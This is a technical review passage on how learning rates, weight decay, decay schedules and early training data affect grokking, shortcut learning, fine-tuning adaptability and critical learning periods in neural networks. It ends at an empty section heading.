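The learning rate strongly affects when a network groks, but it changes the final result only in some settings. In those, a higher rate can move a network out of a poor solution or away from a good one. Nearly all the experiments compare constant learning rates or different starting points, so they provide more evidence about temperature and history than about ramp time.

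### A network trapped without one of its features

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a trap on purpose. They used a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices of weights in a row. Theirs had three layers and 170 weights. The data contained two features, or patterns linking input to output, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. Let a be the strength of one feature in the data, s the strength the network has learned, and λ the strength of the L2 penalty. The loss for that feature is

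loss(s) = ½ · (s − a)² + (3λ/2) · s^(2/3)

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. Three layers produce a strength s with the smallest penalty when each layer has a weight of s^(1/3), and the squares of these weights add up to 3 · s^(2/3).

This penalty rises very steeply near zero. With a = 0.8 and λ = 0.32, learning a strength of 0.001 would reduce the error term by about 0.0008 but add about 0.0048 to the penalty. A network without the feature therefore sits in a local minimum. If the penalty is weak enough, there is another minimum at a larger s, where the network has learned the feature. Both minima exist as long as λ is below

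λ_c = 3 · (a/4)^(4/3)

which is 0.35 for the weaker feature and 0.41 for the stronger one. The measured values were 0.36 and 0.42.

Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network at λ = 0.361, just high enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered λ to 0.32 in one step and kept training. The network eventually learned the feature, but it took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data), compared with about 10 for a network with random starting weights. A network that had lost both features needed more than 10,000. The final settings were identical, so the delay is an example of hysteresis, a dependence on the path taken.

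*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports hysteresis. A network that kept training as the penalty changed stayed accurate at penalties where networks trained from scratch failed. Neither experiment compared fast and slow changes in the penalty.

It is doubtful whether ordinary grokking works like this. Networks that grok normally start from random weights, and here a random start avoided the trap. The loss formula also implies that learning the weaker feature pays off only when λ is below about 0.29. At 0.32, the trapped state would have the lower total loss, which contradicts Ersoy and Wiesner's description. (The caption to their plot gives λ as 0.03, which would fit it.)

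They also reproduced the usual grokking curve by training a trapped network on only 25 examples. But the batch size was 64, so each batch would ordinarily have contained the whole training set, and there would have been no batch noise to help the network escape.

### What halving the learning rate would do

Ersoy and Wiesner also measured the escape time at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with B/η (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts.

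In that law, halving the learning rate halves T_eff, which squares the factor exp(ΔE/T_eff). A wait of 10 times the basic attempt time t₀ would become 100 times t₀, and a wait of 100 times t₀ would become 10,000 times t₀.

The 5,500-epoch wait doesn't fit this law well. It occurred at a learning rate of 0.08, 16 times the highest rate in the fit. If the exponential factor were even 10 at that rate, it would be 10^16 at 0.005, and nobody could have observed an escape at 0.005. So if the law holds over the whole range, the barrier explains very little of the wait at 0.08.

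### When a higher learning rate leads to memorization

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, found a case where a higher learning rate gave a worse result. The network learned addition modulo 127 from only 20% of the addition table (3,225 sums). With the Adam optimizer, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to features made of regular waves, which work for any pair of numbers, while a rate of 0.005 led to memorization.

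Tian's explanation uses a quantity called the energy, which measures how well the output of a single hidden unit matches the right answers in the training data. Training increases each unit's energy, moving it toward a nearby peak. The peaks correspond to general features when there is plenty of data and to memorization when there is very little. Near the boundary between these two cases, both kinds of peak exist, and the memorizing ones can be higher. A small learning rate keeps a unit on the slope of a general peak, while a large one can move it onto the slope of a higher, memorizing peak. In repeated runs with three different moduli, networks trained with small learning rates were more likely to generalize near this boundary.

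The two results differ because the networks start in different places and the training objective favors different solutions. Ersoy and Wiesner describe a network that starts in a poor state when a better state has a lower loss, so more movement helps. In Tian's case, a network within reach of the general solution can do better on the training objective by memorizing, so more movement hurts. Very slow annealing might make the outcome worse in Tian's case, since it would favor the memorizing solution.

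A high learning rate doesn't always hurt in modular arithmetic, either. Tian confirmed an earlier report that a large initial learning rate can produce grokking without regularization, and attributed this to a stronger early signal to the hidden layer. Tian's runs near the boundary compared different learning rates, so they show an effect of step size, not cooling speed.

### Cooling before the jump

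The result closest to a frozen-in flaw is in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023). They trained a three-layer linear network to fill in a 2 × 2 table with one missing entry. Suppose one row is 1, 2 and the other starts with 3. The simplest completion is 6, because each row is then a multiple of the other. A network that uses only one feature must give 6 to fit the three known entries, but a network that uses two can fit them and put almost any number in the fourth.

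At a learning rate of 0.2 and an L2 strength of 0.1, the network started with two features and dropped one at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot copied the network at different times and continued training the copies at a learning rate of 0.02 and an L2 strength of 0.001. Copies made before the network dropped the feature got the missing entry wrong, and copies made afterward got it right.

Their theory suggests that the early copies would stay wrong for a very long time. SGD can drop a feature if it happens to draw examples from the same column of the table many times in a row, while the penalty shrinks the weights for the other column. The run must last roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. In the cooled copies ηλ is 1,000 times smaller, so the run has to be 1,000 times longer, and its probability falls exponentially with its length. The flaw also produces a wrong answer on an unseen entry.

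However, the experiment varied when the cooling happened, not how quickly. It also weakened the penalty along with the learning rate, so either change could have stopped the jump. The theory assumes that each draw is independent. Engineers usually shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating any, which would break up long runs from one column.

Wang and Jacot also disagree with Ersoy and Wiesner about which escapes are possible. They proved that when the learning rate and the penalty are small enough, SGD can drop a feature but has no chance of regaining it. The gradient for each layer contains the other layers' weights as factors, so if a feature's weights are near zero in every layer, the noise that might revive it nearly vanishes too. Wang and Jacot therefore call the usual comparison with heat inadequate, because heat could carry a system over a barrier in either direction.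 Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped networks did gain a feature, perhaps because their penalty was too strong for the theorem to apply.

### Whether a network groks, and when

Larger surveys suggest that the learning rate mainly affects the timing. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. Nearly all grokked at a weight decay of 1.0 or more, whatever the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% grokked, and the learning rate affected whether they did.

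Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a weight decay of about 1.0. But no run lasted more than 150,000 steps, so some of the networks may have needed longer to leave it. The survey also used one run for each combination, and 28 of the runs diverged. The boundary probably also depends on the task, since *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) places a change of regime near 0.3 for networks that learn several tasks at once.

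In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), one network with a weight decay of 0.1 and a very low learning rate took about 570,000 steps to grok, which shows why the time limit matters. Xu also trained networks on six arithmetic operations at six learning rates, three times each, for a total of 108 runs with a weight decay of 1.0. The networks grokked the same four operations at every learning rate and never grokked the other two. The average time to grok fell from about 136,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 to about 200 at 0.01. Xu stopped each run soon after it reached 98% accuracy on unseen examples, so we can't tell from these results whether the fast networks had flaws that the slow ones lacked.

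The "commutator defect" in Xu's paper measures how much the result of two training steps depends on which batch comes first, which is a sign of curvature in the loss. This is a different sense of "defect" from the one in physics. The measure peaked at about 10,000 at low learning rates and only about 20 to 60 at high ones. It describes the loss landscape during training, not errors in the finished network, so the higher peaks are not evidence that slow training leaves more flaws.

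A learning rate that is too high can also keep a network from settling. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that accuracy on one task swung up and down at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of changing cleanly.

The timing also gives a way to test the idea of thermal escape. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, picture memorizing networks as a shell around a core of generalizing ones with smaller weights. Regularization shrinks the weights until the network reaches the core. For Adam with an L2 penalty, the main part of the delay is

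delay ≈ s̄/(ηλ) · log(ρ_M/ρ_G)

where ρ_M and ρ_G are the overall size of the weights when the network first memorizes and first generalizes, and s̄ is a constant that depends on the task. The logarithm appears because a steady percentage loss shrinks the weights exponentially. Kataria's measurements fit this picture. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the weights were always smaller at generalization than at memorization, with a median of 42% of the earlier size.

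| Source | Type of network | Effect of halving the learning rate on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Linear network in a deliberate trap | Squares the exponential factor |
| Luo and colleagues | Network trained with Adam and an L2 penalty | About doubles the main part |
| Xu | Small transformer | Roughly doubles it |
| Kataria | Network with two hidden layers | Multiplies it by about 1.4 |

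The mild dependence in the last three rows suggests that these networks drift toward the general solution rather than reaching it through a rare jump over a barrier. If so, a lower learning rate mostly slows them down.

### Reheating a stuck network

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested whether a long period of memorization does permanent damage. Their control was the effective learning rate, the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. For Adam and similar optimizers it is approximately

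η_eff = η / (overall size of the weights)

If the weights grow during training, the effective learning rate falls even at a constant learning rate. Lyle and colleagues regularly rescaled the weights to a constant size, so that only the schedule determined the effective rate.

A small transformer was trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117, at a learning rate too low for grokking. When the rate was then raised to 0.01 and gradually lowered again, the network grokked, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate. Raising the rate to only 0.001 did not cause grokking.

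The memorized solution lasted as long as the learning rate stayed low, but temporarily raising the rate removed it, much as reheating a metal removes vacancies. The rate had been low from the beginning, though, so the experiment shows that slow learning is reversible but doesn't test whether lowering the rate quickly would cause the same problem.

Reheating also helped image classifiers that had first trained on part of the data. Lyle and colleagues trained networks for 70 epochs on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on all of it. When the weight size was held constant and the learning rate was raised a second time, these networks became as accurate as networks trained on all the data from the start. Networks with unconstrained weights and a single continuous learning-rate decay did worst.

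A high effective rate is not always enough to produce a general solution. In one version of the arithmetic experiment, the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, made the inputs to its attention mechanism too large. Training at a high effective rate produced a general solution only after the researchers added weight decay to the scale of those layers.

### Does any memorization survive?

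A network can grok and still contain parts of its old solution. *ExPLAIND* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues divided grokking into three stages in 2023. First the network memorizes the training data, then it forms a circuit that computes the general rule, and finally regularization removes the memorizing components. If training stops before the third stage is complete, some of those components could remain.

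*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) measured how quickly one such component fades. It studied a part of the weights that has no effect on the network's predictions for the training data, so the training error does nothing to remove it. Only weight decay shrinks it, at a rate of about

ηλ/(1 − β)

per step, where β is the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. Measured rates in 36 combinations of settings matched the exact version of this formula to within 0.01%. Making the component larger postponed grokking without changing any prediction on the training data.

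This gives a simple way for a fast schedule to leave something behind. Without momentum, the fraction of the component that remains is approximately

remaining fraction = exp(−λ · sum of the learning rates over all later steps)

Suppose the weight decay is 1 and the learning rate falls linearly from 0.001 to zero. If this takes 1,000 steps, the learning rates add up to 0.5 and about 61% of the component remains. If it takes 10,000 steps, they add up to 5 and less than 1% remains.

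This effect depends only on the sum of the learning rates, whereas the Kibble–Zurek mechanism depends on the speed at a critical point. Further training at any useful learning rate would finish the cleanup, so the effect doesn't produce a persistent flaw. The calculation applies only to components that the training data don't maintain, and a leftover component may not cause any visible errors.

Memorization that helps with the training data can last longer. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on arithmetic data that included some wrong answers. The networks learned the general rule but also memorized, and regularization or removing the relevant units reduced the memorization. Slower training alone might not reduce it, because memorizing the wrong answers helps the network fit training data that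 the general rule can't.

Longer training can even bring memorization back. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen data dropped substantially in two models long after they had grokked, and in one of them the drop was linked to memorizing particular training examples. Slowing a schedule by adding many more steps could therefore introduce new flaws while removing old ones.

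### The closest test of ramp speed

No one appears to have directly tested ramp time in grokking yet, but Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, varied how fast training crossed a different threshold. If training steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, they overshoot the minimum by more each time, and the network becomes unstable. Itin raised the learning rate past this limit in 81 runs of a small image classifier, at speeds that differed by up to a factor of 100.

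In each run, Itin gave a copy of the network a tiny push in the steepest direction and tracked the gap between the copy and the original. The gap shrank while the ramp was below the limit and grew once the ramp passed it, so it took a while to regain its original size. How far above the limit this happened depended on where the ramp started. At one ramp speed, it happened 11.5% above the limit in a run that started at 10% of the limit, but only 2% above in a run that started at 90%.

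In the theory without noise, this overshoot persists however slow the ramp is. In the Kibble–Zurek mechanism, by contrast, a slower ramp brings the material closer to the critical point before it falls out of equilibrium. Adding a little random noise to the gradients erased the memory of the starting point, and the overshoot then grew with the speed of the ramp. Ordinary training has batch noise, so any such memory would probably be short.

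Itin measured how long the instability took to appear, but not whether the network was worse afterwards. In a separate experiment on modular addition, damping the sudden spikes in training loss reduced the typical largest spike after memorization about fourfold but did not significantly delay grokking, though each method was run only three times.

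## Does lowering the learning rate too early lock in shortcuts or rigidity?

An image classifier that trains at a low learning rate from the start can come to rely on a shortcut, a clue that gives the right answer in training but is missing or misleading elsewhere. Language models that keep a high learning rate until the end of pretraining adapt slightly better to later training. Both effects depend on when the learning rate is lowered. The few comparisons of fast and slow decay show no consistent harm from faster decay, with one possible exception in image classifiers.

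### Two kinds of pattern

A low learning rate often looks better at first. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 was ahead until epoch 60, when they first lowered both rates. After that, the network that started at 0.1 did better on unseen images.

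To explain this, they invented a dataset with two kinds of pattern. The noisy pattern is spread thinly over many numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers separates the two classes, but finding the right weights takes many examples. The clean pattern has only three forms, which lie close together in a row. The middle form belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so no weighted sum can separate them. A network with hidden units, however, can memorize them from a few examples. Of the N training examples, 20% contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one, and 60% both.

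At a high learning rate, random noise keeps changing which hidden units are active. The clean pattern needs a precise arrangement of active units, so the network can't learn it yet and instead learns the noisy pattern from all 0.8N examples that contain it. When the rate drops, the network learns the clean pattern from the 0.2N examples that contain only that pattern, which are enough to learn it.

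At a low rate, the network memorizes the clean pattern almost at once. It then gives the right answer for the 0.6N examples with both patterns, and these nearly stop contributing to the gradient. With the loss that Li and colleagues used, the pull of one example on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m measures how strongly the network favors the right class. The pull is 0.5 at m = 0 but only about 0.007 at m = 5. That leaves just 0.2N examples to teach the noisy pattern, so the network makes more mistakes on new examples that contain nothing else.

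These proportions simplify the theorem, in which the noisy pattern has d dimensions and only about d/2 examples contain that pattern alone. That is too few to determine the right weights. The high-rate network's error is smaller by a factor of order √(d/N), ignoring logarithms. The result for low rates holds over a range of final training losses, so a little more training doesn't remove the flaw. But the proof covers only a two-layer network, and it replaces batch noise with random noise that is equally strong in every direction.

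### A patch in the middle of the picture

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on real images by adding a patch of 7 × 7 pixels to the middle of most CIFAR-10 training images. The patches all had the same random pattern, varied slightly by class. A fifth of the images never had a patch. The others appeared sometimes as a patch alone and more often as a picture with a patch, so about 64% of the training inputs contained both.

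One network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then at 0.004 for another 30. A second trained at 0.004 for all 60. The low-rate network learned to use the patch very quickly, while the high-rate network did not use it until the rate dropped. The table gives their final accuracy on unseen images without patches, and that of similar networks trained without patches.

| Learning rate | Trained with patches | Trained on all 50,000 ordinary images | Trained on 10,000 ordinary images |
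|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.004 | 87.61% | About 90% | About 76% |
| 0.004 throughout | 69.89% | About 83% | About 65% |

The patches reduced the high-rate network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the low-rate network's by about 13. The low-rate network was not much more accurate than if it had trained on the 10,000 unpatched images alone.

A third network trained at 0.004 throughout, but the researchers added random noise to its internal signals and removed almost all of it after epoch 30. It reached 81.36%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Its learning rate was as low as the second network's, so short steps can't explain most of the gap. This supports the comparison with temperature, although noise in the signals isn't quite the same as noise in the weight updates.

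The dependence on the patch is a flaw that a user could encounter. It probably isn't just a lag in training, because the low-rate network spent twice as many epochs at the final rate as the high-rate one. But the experiment doesn't show that lowering the learning rate quickly causes the flaw. The high-rate network went from 0.1 to 0.004 in a single step, a 25-fold drop, and it did best. The flawed network had a low rate from the beginning. A slower drop might have done even better, but Li and colleagues didn't compare different speeds.

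### When a low rate does no harm

A low starting learning rate doesn't always cause harm. In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019), You, Wang and colleagues built a dataset with ten classes. Half of the examples had simple patterns, with ten variants per class, and the other half had complex patterns, with a hundred variants per class. A low constant rate gave roughly the same accuracy as a high rate followed by decay. But when the researchers added 10% noisy examples, the low-rate network memorized more of the noise and did worse on the complex patterns.

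They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the gradient computed over all the images at once, which removes the batch noise. The final result was then almost the same no matter when they lowered the learning rate. The temperature comparison predicts this, because it treats lowering the learning rate as reducing the noise, and here there was no batch noise to reduce.

Keeping the learning rate high doesn't seem to help once progress has stopped. You et al. tried a rule that lowers the rate as soon as the training loss levels off. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the rule shortened training from 90 epochs to 81, and accuracy went from 75.80% to 75.91%. "Too early" therefore seems to mean before the network has learned what it can at the high rate.

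### Language models that skip the decay

For language models, the main concern is whether lowering the learning rate leaves a network too rigid for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts it to new data or behavior. You et al. found a hint of this in image classifiers. They saved copies of an ImageNet network before and after each of two drops in the learning rate, then tested how well the copies transferred to four other image datasets. What the network learned after the second drop transferred less well than what it learned after the first. When the researchers kept the learned features fixed, training after the second drop slightly lowered accuracy on sketches, from 64.58% to 64.18%. But when they let the whole network change, the copy trained through both drops did best on all four datasets.

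Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite order in language models. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 350 billion tokens (word pieces) and models with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. After warmup, the learning rate stayed at its peak for some models and decayed to 10% of the peak or to zero for others. They then fine-tuned all the models on examples of following instructions, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each one.

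The table compares the models trained without decay to the best decayed model on each measure. The scores are averages over tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and general knowledge. For models that had mid-training (an extra stage on selected data), the averages also include additional tests such as mathematics. A higher loss is worse.

| Training before fine-tuning | Difference in loss before fine-tuning | Difference in score after fine-tuning |
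|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion weights, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 points |
| 8 billion weights, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 points |

In all six comparisons, the models without decay looked worse before fine-tuning and better after it. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, since a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

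The averages also combine very different results on individual tests. Among the 8-billion-weight models with mid-training, the one without decay beat the best decayed model by 7.4 points on school mathematics problems but was 5.6 points behind on instruction-following and 6.6 behind on general knowledge. Skipping the decay therefore didn't make the model better at learning everything.

Even the models without decay had their learning rate lowered eventually, because fine-tuning followed a cosine schedule down to zero. The experiment therefore compares lowering the rate before the new data arrive with lowering it while the model learns from them. It resembles the patch experiment, where the successful network's rate also fell after it had learned from most of its data. Because fine-tuning made only one pass through the examples, we don't know whether the decayed models' disadvantage would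 persist with more training.

### Adaptability from stronger weight decay

Engineers can also change how adaptable a model is without changing the learning-rate schedule. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning and other tasks. A common default strength is 0.1, but for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

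For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the default gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, while strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning, both of these models did noticeably better than the default, and 0.3 did best. As in Yano and colleagues' experiments, pretraining loss poorly predicted which model would adapt best.

Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons. With stronger weight decay, simple classifiers could more easily identify a text's topic or mood from the model's internal signals, the model fitted its training data less closely, and some of its attention matrices became simpler. Work by Lyle and colleagues on stuck networks suggests another possible reason. Smaller weights raise the effective learning rate, so stronger weight decay may keep it higher at the same nominal rate. Whatever the reason, a model's rigidity doesn't necessarily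 mean its learning rate was lowered too fast.

### Learning order, sharpness or trapping?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these effects. Li and colleagues' explanation, learning order, accounts for both the size of the accuracy loss in the patch experiment and the late learning of the patch at the high rate. But it doesn't follow that a high rate always favors simple patterns.

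Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, tested this with a wide range of starting rates. They trained image classifiers at a constant starting rate for 200 epochs, then at a low rate for another 200. In their main experiments they held the overall size of the weights constant, as Lyle and colleagues did. At low starting rates, the network settled into a minimum. At medium rates, its loss leveled off but the network didn't settle into a minimum, and at very high rates it learned nothing. The best final networks came from a narrow band of starting rates just above the highest rate at which the network settled.

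To see what the networks had learned, the researchers filtered the test images to keep only coarse, medium or fine detail. Networks trained with low starting rates relied about equally on different levels of detail. Networks trained with starting rates in the best band relied mainly on medium detail, which is more complex than background color or broad shapes but more useful for recognizing objects. A high rate can therefore favor a complex pattern if the pattern is useful enough.

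In an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to give the right answer, networks started in the best band of learning rates concentrated on a few features, while those started at low rates learned a little about all of them and generalized poorly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that some features may work in training but mislead elsewhere. A high starting rate therefore doesn't guarantee protection from shortcuts, because the network may concentrate on those features.

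Yano and colleagues favor sharpness, the steepness of the loss around the final weights. They measured it as the sum of the curvatures in all directions,

sharpness = ∂²L/∂θ₁² + ∂²L/∂θ₂² + ∂²L/∂θ₃² + …

where L is the loss and θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on are the weights. If the loss surface is flat, fine-tuning can move the weights without undoing what the model already knows. Sharpness was about two to three times higher in models with decay than in those without. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-weight model, higher sharpness went with lower scores after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709.

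This is weak evidence that sharpness causes rigidity. If each of the seven schedules counts as one point, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Decay also changes many other things, including the loss and how far the weights travel. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that among networks that settled at a constant low learning rate, the less sharp ones were more accurate, but the pattern was more complicated for networks that started at medium rates that were then lowered.

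There is some direct evidence that a very low learning rate can trap a network in a worse minimum. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues raised the rate of a network that had settled at a very low one, it could jump to a different, better minimum, and the error rose along the straight line between the two. However, the network then did about as well as one trained at the new rate from scratch, so starting at a low rate did no lasting harm.

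The order of learning could lead a network to a shortcut, and a barrier could then keep it there. But a barrier may not be necessary in the patch experiment. Once the patch gives the right answer for most training images, those images contribute little gradient, so the network can keep relying on the patch even without a barrier. Raising the learning rate in a network that already depends on the patch would show whether a higher rate alone can end that dependence. Removing the patches from its training images would restore the gradient and test whether the small gradient was keeping the network there.

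### Does the speed of the decay matter?

Most of these experiments compare starting rates, or decay with no decay. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, instead studied how much of a warmup-stable-decay run should go to the decay. For a language model with a billion weights, the best share of the run, in percent, was approximately

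R = 598,700 · T^(−0.946)

where T is the total number of steps. Multiplying the share by T gives the length of the decay.

| Total steps | Best share for the decay | Length of the decay |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 35% | About 10,400 steps |
| 100,000 | 11% | About 11,100 steps |
| 300,000 | 3.9% | About 11,800 steps |

The best decay therefore takes almost as many steps in a short run as in a long one. This fits the river-valley model, in which the time a network needs to settle doesn't depend on how long it trained beforehand. A higher peak rate also required a longer decay, and in ordinary language models, doubling the peak lengthened the best decay by about 60%. But Wang and colleagues calculated these optimal shares from a formula fitted to loss curves and didn't look for lasting flaws.

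The experiments of Yano and colleagues contain a more useful comparison, although they weren't designed for it. In their warmup-stable-decay runs, the learning rate fell linearly over the last quarter of training. In other runs, it fell linearly over nearly the whole of training, about four times more slowly. Both had the same peak rate, final rate and number of steps. When the rate fell to zero, the smaller model's scores after fine-tuning were 53.1 with the fast decay and 53.2 with the slow one, and the larger model's were 53.6 and 53.9. When it fell to 10% of the peak, the fast decay scored higher for the smaller model and slightly lower for the larger one.

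The results were also mixed after mid-training, with the faster decay 2.0 to 2.6 points ahead in the standard runs but up to one point behind in the run on 2 trillion tokens. Models with a fast decay also spent longer at the peak learning rate, which may have helped them and hidden some harm from the faster decay. Still, if fast decay caused large and general harm, it should have shown up in these results.

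None of these language-model comparisons followed an abrupt transition. The table shows where the experiments come closest to one and which varied how fast the learning rate decayed.

| Source | Main comparison | Abrupt change | Different speeds of decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | High and low starting rates | The network learns the patch soon after the rate drops | No |
| You and colleagues | Decay and constant rates | Accuracy rises sharply after each drop | No |
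| Yano and colleagues | Decay and no decay | None reported | Yes, as a side effect |
| Han and colleagues | Strengths of weight decay | None reported | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Shares of the run spent on decay | None reported | Yes, but only for the loss |
| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | Many starting rates | Boundary between settling and not settling | One drop or two |

In the first two cases, the sudden drop in the learning rate itself triggers the abrupt change. The boundary that Sadrtdinov and colleagues studied is a better candidate for a phase transition. The training loss behaves much like an order parameter, falling close to zero below the boundary and leveling off at a clearly higher value above it. The time a network needs to settle also rises steeply near the boundary. Experimenters control the ramp when they lower the learning rate through this boundary, whereas most grokking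 experiments lack a controlled ramp. However, the boundary shifts somewhat with the length of training, so it may only mark where settling becomes too slow to observe.

Near this boundary, a more gradual decay did help. Networks whose learning rate started well above the boundary and dropped straight to a low value were less accurate than those whose rate started just above it. Holding the rate just above the boundary for 200 epochs before the final drop recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. This resembles Kirkpatrick's advice to cool slowly in the range where freezing happens.

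The stop also gave the network 200 more epochs of training, but extra training at the final rate probably wouldn't have had the same effect, because the networks had already settled completely there. The researchers compared only one stop with none, and they measured overall accuracy rather than a specific unwanted behavior. Networks that had already trained just above the boundary reached the same accuracy after a single drop, however low the final rate was, so a sudden decay seems to do harm only when it skips that range.

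## Do early data and curricula leave permanent marks?

Early training data can leave marks that survive long training on better data. In some experiments the network clearly loses accuracy, while in others the mark appears only in its internal signals. Most of these experiments switched the data in a single step and varied when the switch happened. The few that varied how quickly the data changed found little or no benefit from changing it slowly.

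### Blurred pictures

A kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sight in that eye, while the same covering later does little harm. Biologists call this sensitive window a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether an image classifier has one too. They blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for 160 more epochs, the same number given to a network trained only on sharp pictures.

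If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, when the network was improving fastest, and had little or no effect late in training.

The lasting effect also depended on how the data was damaged. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels left no lasting mark. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blurred ones that pictures have no fine detail. After long training on blurred pictures, the network relied on its top layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after training switched to sharp pictures.

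The falling learning rate could have caused this. It dropped by 3% every epoch, so by epoch 60 it was about a sixth of its starting value, and a network with a long blur period began training on sharp images when the rate was already low. But Achille and colleagues found a similar critical period, over a longer time scale, with a constant learning rate. That rate was only a fiftieth of the other schedule's starting value, so we don't know whether a network kept at a high learning rate would have recovered.

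They also doubted that the blur had pushed the network into a single bad minimum. The network would then either fall in or escape, whereas the final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. (A series of small traps could also produce a smooth decline.) Their alternative explanation uses a measure of how strongly the weights affect the outputs,

tr(F) = average of |∇ log p(y|x)|²

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for picture x, and the labels are random draws from the network's own predictions. This number rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network passes through narrow, steep regions of the loss while it forms its main features, then settles in a wide valley that it can't easily leave.

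### The same effect without cooling or noise

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reduced the problem to linear networks like those of Ersoy and Wiesner. The networks were trained to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 of its entries. They trained first on a table built from ten features, then for 30,000 epochs on one built from five. When the first stage was long enough, a three-layer network kept surplus features and predicted the missing entries worse. Using a table with two or five features in the first stage did no harm.

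The learning rate was constant, and every step used all the known entries, so there was no batch noise. This critical period therefore needed neither a falling temperature nor any temperature at all. The researchers trace it to depth and to the structure of the data. In a network of D layers that starts from small weights, the strength s of a feature grows as

ds/dt = D · s^(2 − 2/D) · (pull from the data)

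With one layer, the exponent is zero and every feature responds equally to the same pull. With three layers, a feature of strength 0.01 responds about 460 times more slowly than one of strength 1. Features from the practice period are already strong, so they respond much faster than new ones. If they can help fit the new entries, training does little to build the right features. One-layer networks showed no critical period, but they predicted the missing entries badly in every case.

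With more data (3,000 or 4,000 known entries), the practice period made no difference, and with 4,000 the network ended with exactly five features. The practice period had a lasting effect only where several solutions fitted the training data. Wang and Jacot's network could drop a surplus feature, but batch noise helped it do so.

Kleinman and colleagues also built a network with two parallel paths and blocked one of them for the first 150 epochs. The open path learned every feature and kept them all after the block ended. Blocking a path later affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes such results to a winner-take-all contest that the experimenters created by handicapping half of the network. That objection doesn't obviously apply to the table experiment, which had only one path. The early block left a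 permanent mark on the two-path network but did no harm, because the network gave the same answers whichever path had learned the features. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), however, longer periods of early blur lowered the final accuracy of nonlinear networks with two inputs, and the effect was larger in deeper networks.

### Starting with half the data

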